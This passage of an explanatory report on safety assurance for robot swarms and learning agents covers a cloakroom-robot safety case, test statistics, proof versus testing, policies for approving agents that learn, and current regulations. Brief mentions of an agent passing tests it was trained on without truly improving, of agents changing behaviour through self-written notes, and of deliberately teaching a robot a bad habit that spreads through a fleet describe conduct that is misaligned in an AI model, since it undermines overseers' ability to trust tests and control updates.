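The data stage shows how AERoS adapts AMLAS. AMLAS has four criteria for data: relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. AERoS keeps these criteria but applies them largely to tests of the swarm. For balance, for example, testers repeat the simulations equally across all test environments and cover each type of fault. AERoS also limits the data each robot can store and share. A cloakroom robot may store up to 2 gigabytes and exchange data only with robots within 5 metres, so engineers cannot rely on a design that needs a map of the whole swarm.

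The fourth stage departs furthest from AMLAS, which expects developers to train a model. In AERoS, developers may write the robots' rules by hand, copy them from nature or evolve them by computer. The process helps them organise the search for rules and record their reasons, but it doesn't tell them how to derive rules for individual robots from a requirement on the group, which is the step that usually goes wrong. The tests in this stage measure performance, such as the delivery rate, so a set of rules can pass them and still fail the safety checks in the next stage. If that happens, the developers return to an earlier stage.

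The 2023 paper illustrates AERoS only with the cloakroom and includes only the first of the six template arguments. Abeywickrama and colleagues leave a full worked example and other swarms, such as one that watches for wildfires, to future work. They don't cover robots that learn individually, for which they suggest using AMLAS as well. AERoS is a reasonable plan for a safety case, but the paper doesn't show that a case built this way would satisfy an independent reviewer.

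### A safety case for the cloakroom

A short case for the cloakroom could look like this:

- **Top claim:** five robots can collect carriers in the test arena for 200 seconds with an acceptable risk to people.
  - **Exit:** no robot enters the red zone.
  - **Collisions:** the swarm has fewer than one collision above 0.5 metres per second in a day.
  - **Movement:** fewer than 10% of the robots stand still outside the delivery site.
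  - **Supervision:** a trained person can step in when a robot needs help.
- **Assumptions:** these are all the important hazards, and only trained staff enter the arena.

The top claim depends on all four claims below it. The trials have already refuted the exit claim, because real robots were in the red zone for more than a third of the time, and more trials of the same design cannot change that.

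Nobody has refuted the collision claim, but less than 17 minutes of physical trials is too little to support it. The movement claim is weaker because Abeywickrama and colleagues (2024) count breaches of the 10% limit among the unsafe situations in the fast simulation. They suggest spreading the robots out more. For supervision, the 2023 requirements give each trained person 5 to 20 robots to monitor and allow fewer than five robots to ask for help at once. The trials did not test whether one person can cope with that.

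A developer whose claim fails can change the claim, the conditions or the system. Weakening the claim to "robots are in the red zone less than half the time" would make it true, but no fire officer would accept it. Changing the conditions, for example by moving the swarm to a separate storeroom, is more honest. The developer has to redesign the swarm for it to work in the public room.

### What the redesigned swarm would have to show

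Suppose the developer installs the proposed Bluetooth beacon at the exit, and the operator wants at most a 1% chance that any robot enters the red zone during a six-hour event. To show this directly with 95% confidence, testers would need to run 299 complete events without a violation, or about 75 days of continuous operation.

They can do it faster by dividing the claim. Suppose the five robots head towards the exit 180 times in an event, or about once every ten minutes per robot. If testers send robots towards the beacon 3,000 times and the robots turn away every time, the testers can be 95% confident that the beacon fails on at most 0.1% of approaches. This is not enough by itself, because a 0.1% failure rate over 180 approaches could still give a 16% chance of a violation.

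The developer could therefore add a backup. The robots already recognise carriers and walls by printed tags, so tags beside the exit could also make them turn away. The chance of a violation in one event would then be at most about

180 × 0.001 × q,

where q is the chance that the tags fail when the beacon has failed. The result stays below 1% if q is no more than one in 18. Testers can check this by switching the beacon off and repeating the approach 53 times without a failure. At 30 seconds per approach, both sets of tests take about 25 hours. As each result has 95% confidence, the combined result has at least 90%.

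A reviewer should question the link between the two tests. Switching off the beacon tests the robot's response to a silent beacon, but a robot with failed brakes or a crashed program would not respond to either the beacon or the tags. Testers need to produce those faults as well, or the developer has to add a separate device that cuts the motors. Someone also has to count the approaches at real events, because the calculation depends on the figure of 180.

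The redesign also affects the other claims. Keeping robots out of the red and amber zones removes 23% of the small arena and makes the rest about 30% more crowded, so earlier evidence about collisions and stationary robots no longer applies. The developer must also add a claim that robots outside the zones don't block the route to the exit. Testing the exit alone would therefore not be enough, and Abeywickrama and colleagues plan to repeat their whole range of checks after a redesign.

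### What proof contributes

The new evidence could include a mathematical proof, for example that two robots never hold the pass for the amber zone at once. Engineers disagree about how much such a proof adds to a safety case. In *Assurance of Agent Systems*, Winikoff (2010) argues that formal verification by itself is too narrow, and uses one of his own proofs to show why.

His example is a robot that clears rubbish from a grid. He defines a number that measures how much work is left, and shows that picking up, dropping or looking for rubbish always reduces it. Moving leaves it unchanged, but the robot never moves twice in a row. The number must therefore reach zero, which means the grid is clean.

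When he ran the program, it sometimes stopped with rubbish still on the floor and sometimes looped forever. The proof depended on assumptions he had not written down, including that a bin exists and that the robot's picture of the grid is correct. If that picture shows a dirty square as clean, the robot never goes there. A hundred random tests exposed two kinds of error, and 1,000 exposed four.

Winikoff also cites MacKenzie's analysis of about 1,100 computer-related deaths up to 1992. Faulty interaction between people and computers caused more than 90% of them, physical faults such as electromagnetic interference caused 4%, and software bugs caused no more than 3%. Winikoff concludes that checking a program against its specification would have prevented few of these deaths, and that verification should also cover the people and organisations around the program.

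These figures are weak evidence about modern swarms because they are more than 30 years old and 28 of the roughly 30 deaths from software bugs came from a single failure of a missile-defence system. One more such event would have nearly doubled the share. The figures also concern mistakes in code, whereas the corridor deadlock is a mistake in the design of the robots' rules, and a proof about the group can reveal it even if every line of code matches its specification. Winikoff's point about hidden assumptions is stronger, because it applies to any proof.

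He doesn't want to abandon proof, because agents can behave in too many ways to test them all, and testing tasks separately doesn't show that they work in sequence. If testers check that a robot can fetch a jacket and that it can deliver one, they may still miss a fetch that leaves the robot in a position from which it can't deliver the jacket. A proof can rule this out by showing that every successful fetch meets the conditions for delivery.

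The real disagreement is therefore about how to combine the methods. Winikoff proposes moving from tests to proof in small steps and changing one thing at a time:

1. Compare random tests of the program with tests of every starting situation on a small grid.
2. Run the same exhaustive tests on an abstract model.
3. Compare the results for the model with a proof that covers every size.

If two neighbouring steps give different results, engineers know where to look for the cause. In one example, the program used −1 to mean "unknown", which sometimes let it recover by accident from an error that stopped the model.

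In *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, Webster, Western and colleagues (2016) studied a robot that hands a table leg to a person. They checked the same requirement with a formal model, a simulation and experiments on the real robot. When the results differed, they looked for the mistake, corrected the model or the requirement, and repeated the checks. The three methods eventually agreed on the rate of successful handovers to within 0.1%. The robot met the looser of two targets but missed the stricter one.

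This close agreement is less impressive than it looks because the team had corrected the sensor and grip failure rates in its models along the way, so the models were no longer independent of the experiments. Webster and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments alone would have given a similar success rate. The better argument for their approach is that the simulation revealed a software error that had not shown up in the experiments. The team then added the error to the formal model to explore its consequences.

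They also suggest using the lowest estimate if disagreement remains. If three methods put a system's reliability at 92%, 93% and 98%, all three support the claim that it is at least 92%. But this is safe only if the lowest figure is not too high. If it came from 46 successes in 50 trials, the true rate could be as low as about 83% through chance alone.

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes another case in which physical tests corrected a model. A robot arm designed to catch space debris seemed to meet its requirements in simulation, but hardware tests revealed gaps. The workshop report still describes the assurance of autonomous systems as unresolved.

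In a safety case, each method has a defined role. The proof about the amber-zone pass assumes that the beacon never issues a second pass. The safety case turns this assumption into a claim with its own evidence, such as tests of the beacon after a power cut. A safety case for Winikoff's example would have included a claim about the bin, and somebody would have had to check it.

### Four policies for agents that learn

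Developers and regulators can deal with learning agents in four main ways:

| Policy | Evidence needed | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze learning before release | Tests of the final version, and a check that nothing in it still learns | The surroundings change and the agent doesn't |
| Approve each new version | New tests of every version, including mixed fleets | Approval takes too long, or a bad version passes by luck |
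| Approve a set of changes in advance | Tests across the permitted range, and a fixed procedure for each update | Permitted changes add up to something nobody tested |
| Allow live learning within enforced limits | Proof and tests of the limits, and a way to restore an earlier state | The limits leave out a hazard |

*Freezing* is the easiest policy to review, but reviewers must check for less obvious kinds of learning. A language-model agent with fixed weights can still change its behaviour by writing notes to itself, and a robot can do so by updating its map. A frozen group may also become unsafe when its surroundings change. If the cloakroom robots learned to recognise people in winter coats, they may be worse at recognising them in summer clothes, so the operator has to keep measuring their performance.

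*Approving each version* lets the agents improve, but repeated testing raises the chance that an unacceptable version will pass. Suppose a test wrongly passes an unacceptable version 5% of the time. If the developer submits 20 unacceptable versions, the chance that at least one passes is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). The reviewer should therefore count failed attempts as well as successes. The developer should also use new test situations, because a version trained to pass the old ones may have learned little else.

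*Approving changes in advance* saves time when updates are frequent and similar. The approved plan specifies what may change and by how much, which data the developer may use, which tests each update must pass and what happens if an update fails. For the cloakroom, the plan might let robots adjust their routes and cruising speed but not their braking or the exit rule.

Small permitted changes can add up. If each update is allowed to perform up to 1% worse than the last, 20 updates could reduce the swarm's performance by 18%, so each update should be compared with the original version as well as the previous one. Changes can also combine in untested ways. Ten settings with three permitted values each give 59,049 versions of a single robot, and far more versions of a fleet in which every robot chooses its own settings.

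With *live learning*, most of the evidence concerns the limits around the agent rather than the agent itself. The reviewer needs to know that these limits work, that the robots can't alter them and that they cover the group's hazards. Robots could obey a shield around the red zone and still learn to wait in a ring around the exit. Someone could also deliberately teach one robot a bad habit, and if the robots share what they learn, the whole fleet may pick it up overnight.

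One system can use several of these policies. The cloakroom's developer could freeze the exit rule, submit each collision-avoidance change for approval, approve a range of speeds in advance and let the robots learn routes as they work. The right policy for each function depends mainly on how much harm a mistake could do before someone notices it.

### What authorities allow

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 allows some changes to be approved in advance. Under Article 43(4), a high-risk AI system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. For a system that continues to learn in use, a change does not count as substantial if the provider determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. A change outside that description may require a new assessment, so the rule does not allow open-ended learning.

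These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows something similar for medical devices, called a "predetermined change control plan". Under its final guidance of December 2024, the plan should describe the planned changes, set out a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The assessment should also cover the combined effect of all the changes, which helps with untested combinations within one device.

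Aviation authorities are more cautious. The second issue of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concept paper on machine learning (2024) covers models that learn before approval but not learning in operation. The *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) treats "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, and "learning" AI, which keeps changing, as different assurance problems. The roadmap is a plan for the agency's work and does not itself create a way to approve aircraft that learn in flight.

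The January 2023 edition of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to go through testing and evaluation again if their operating state changes, for example through machine learning. The tests must show that the system has kept its safety features and still works as intended. On a strict reading, this leaves little room for a weapon that learns continuously in the field, because every relevant change would require retesting.

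| Text | Closest policy | How far it deals with groups |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Changes approved in advance | Documentation must describe interaction with other AI systems |
| FDA guidance | Changes approved in advance | Covers combined changes to a device, not a fleet that learns separately |
| EASA concept paper | Freezing | No separate method for swarms |
| FAA roadmap | Freezing first, with learning in use as a separate problem | No separate method for swarms |
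| Directive 3000.09 | Testing again after a change | No separate method for swarms |

None of these texts explains how to approve a group whose members learn separately. In their 2023 review, Abeywickrama and colleagues likewise found that none of the guidance they examined, including EASA's, was aimed at robot swarms. A developer can partly fill this gap by treating the whole fleet as the system under review, so that a change to one robot counts as a change to the fleet and the tests have to include the other robots.

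### Updating a safety case from operating data

A safety case can become out of date even if the system does not learn. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) proposes connecting the safety argument to data from the running system. Developers identify the claims and assumptions most likely to change, monitor them, analyse what new data mean for the argument, and change the system or the case in response.

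In the redesigned cloakroom, for example, the argument was based on 180 approaches to the exit per event. If the logs record 400, the upper limit on the risk rises from 1% to about 2.2%, even though no robot has entered the red zone and no part has failed. The operator could then use fewer robots, move the shelves so that fewer routes pass the exit, or collect enough new evidence to support a lower failure rate for the beacon.

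Some of this updating can be automatic. Yan and colleagues built software that takes a requirement in structured English, translates it into a formal property, sends it to a suitable verification tool and puts the result into the safety case. If engineers change the model of the robot's software, the program can repeat the proofs. Yan and colleagues suggest that a robot that adapts in use could also repeat the proofs before accepting a change, and reject any change that fails them. If the requirement itself changes, a person has to rewrite it.

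The method was applied to four systems, including a screw-removing robot that adapts to new types of screw and a safety monitor for an underwater vehicle. Each case concerns the software of a single system. The new proofs also describe the model, not what the robots actually do on the floor, so they wouldn't show that the robots now approach the exit more often. Automatic updates keep the evidence current, but people still need to check whether the claims and assumptions are appropriate.

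### Certificates for systems that meet at run time

In an open system, the final combination may not exist until two machines connect. *Conditional Safety Certification of Open Adaptive Systems* (Schneider and Trapp, 2013) proposes that each machine carry a conditional certificate, which safety engineers write and approve during development. The certificate lists what the machine guarantees, what it requires from its partners in return, and what it must check itself. When machines connect, their computers compare these lists and work out which guarantees hold for the combination.

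Suppose a cloakroom robot has to pass through an automatic door from another manufacturer. Its certificate could offer two guarantees:

| If the door guarantees to report people within | The robot can safely drive through at |
|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 0.5 metres per second |
| 1 second | 0.25 metres per second |
| No guarantee | It must stop and ask for help |

If the door's certificate guarantees a report within 0.5 seconds, the robot uses the lower speed. Nobody has to certify every pair of robot and door in advance, which matters when either may change. If the door's sensor fails, the door withdraws its guarantee, and the robot stops and asks for help. These certificates resemble the contracts between shielded agents, except that engineers approve the conditions before anyone knows which machines will meet.

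The method works only if the manufacturers define their terms the same way. If the door measures its delay from when it recognises a person, but the robot's engineers meant from when the person appears, the certificates will match even though the combination is unsafe. The computers also compare only the conditions that engineers thought to include. Two robots with valid certificates for avoiding collisions could still deadlock in a corridor unless at least one certificate requires the other robot to give way.
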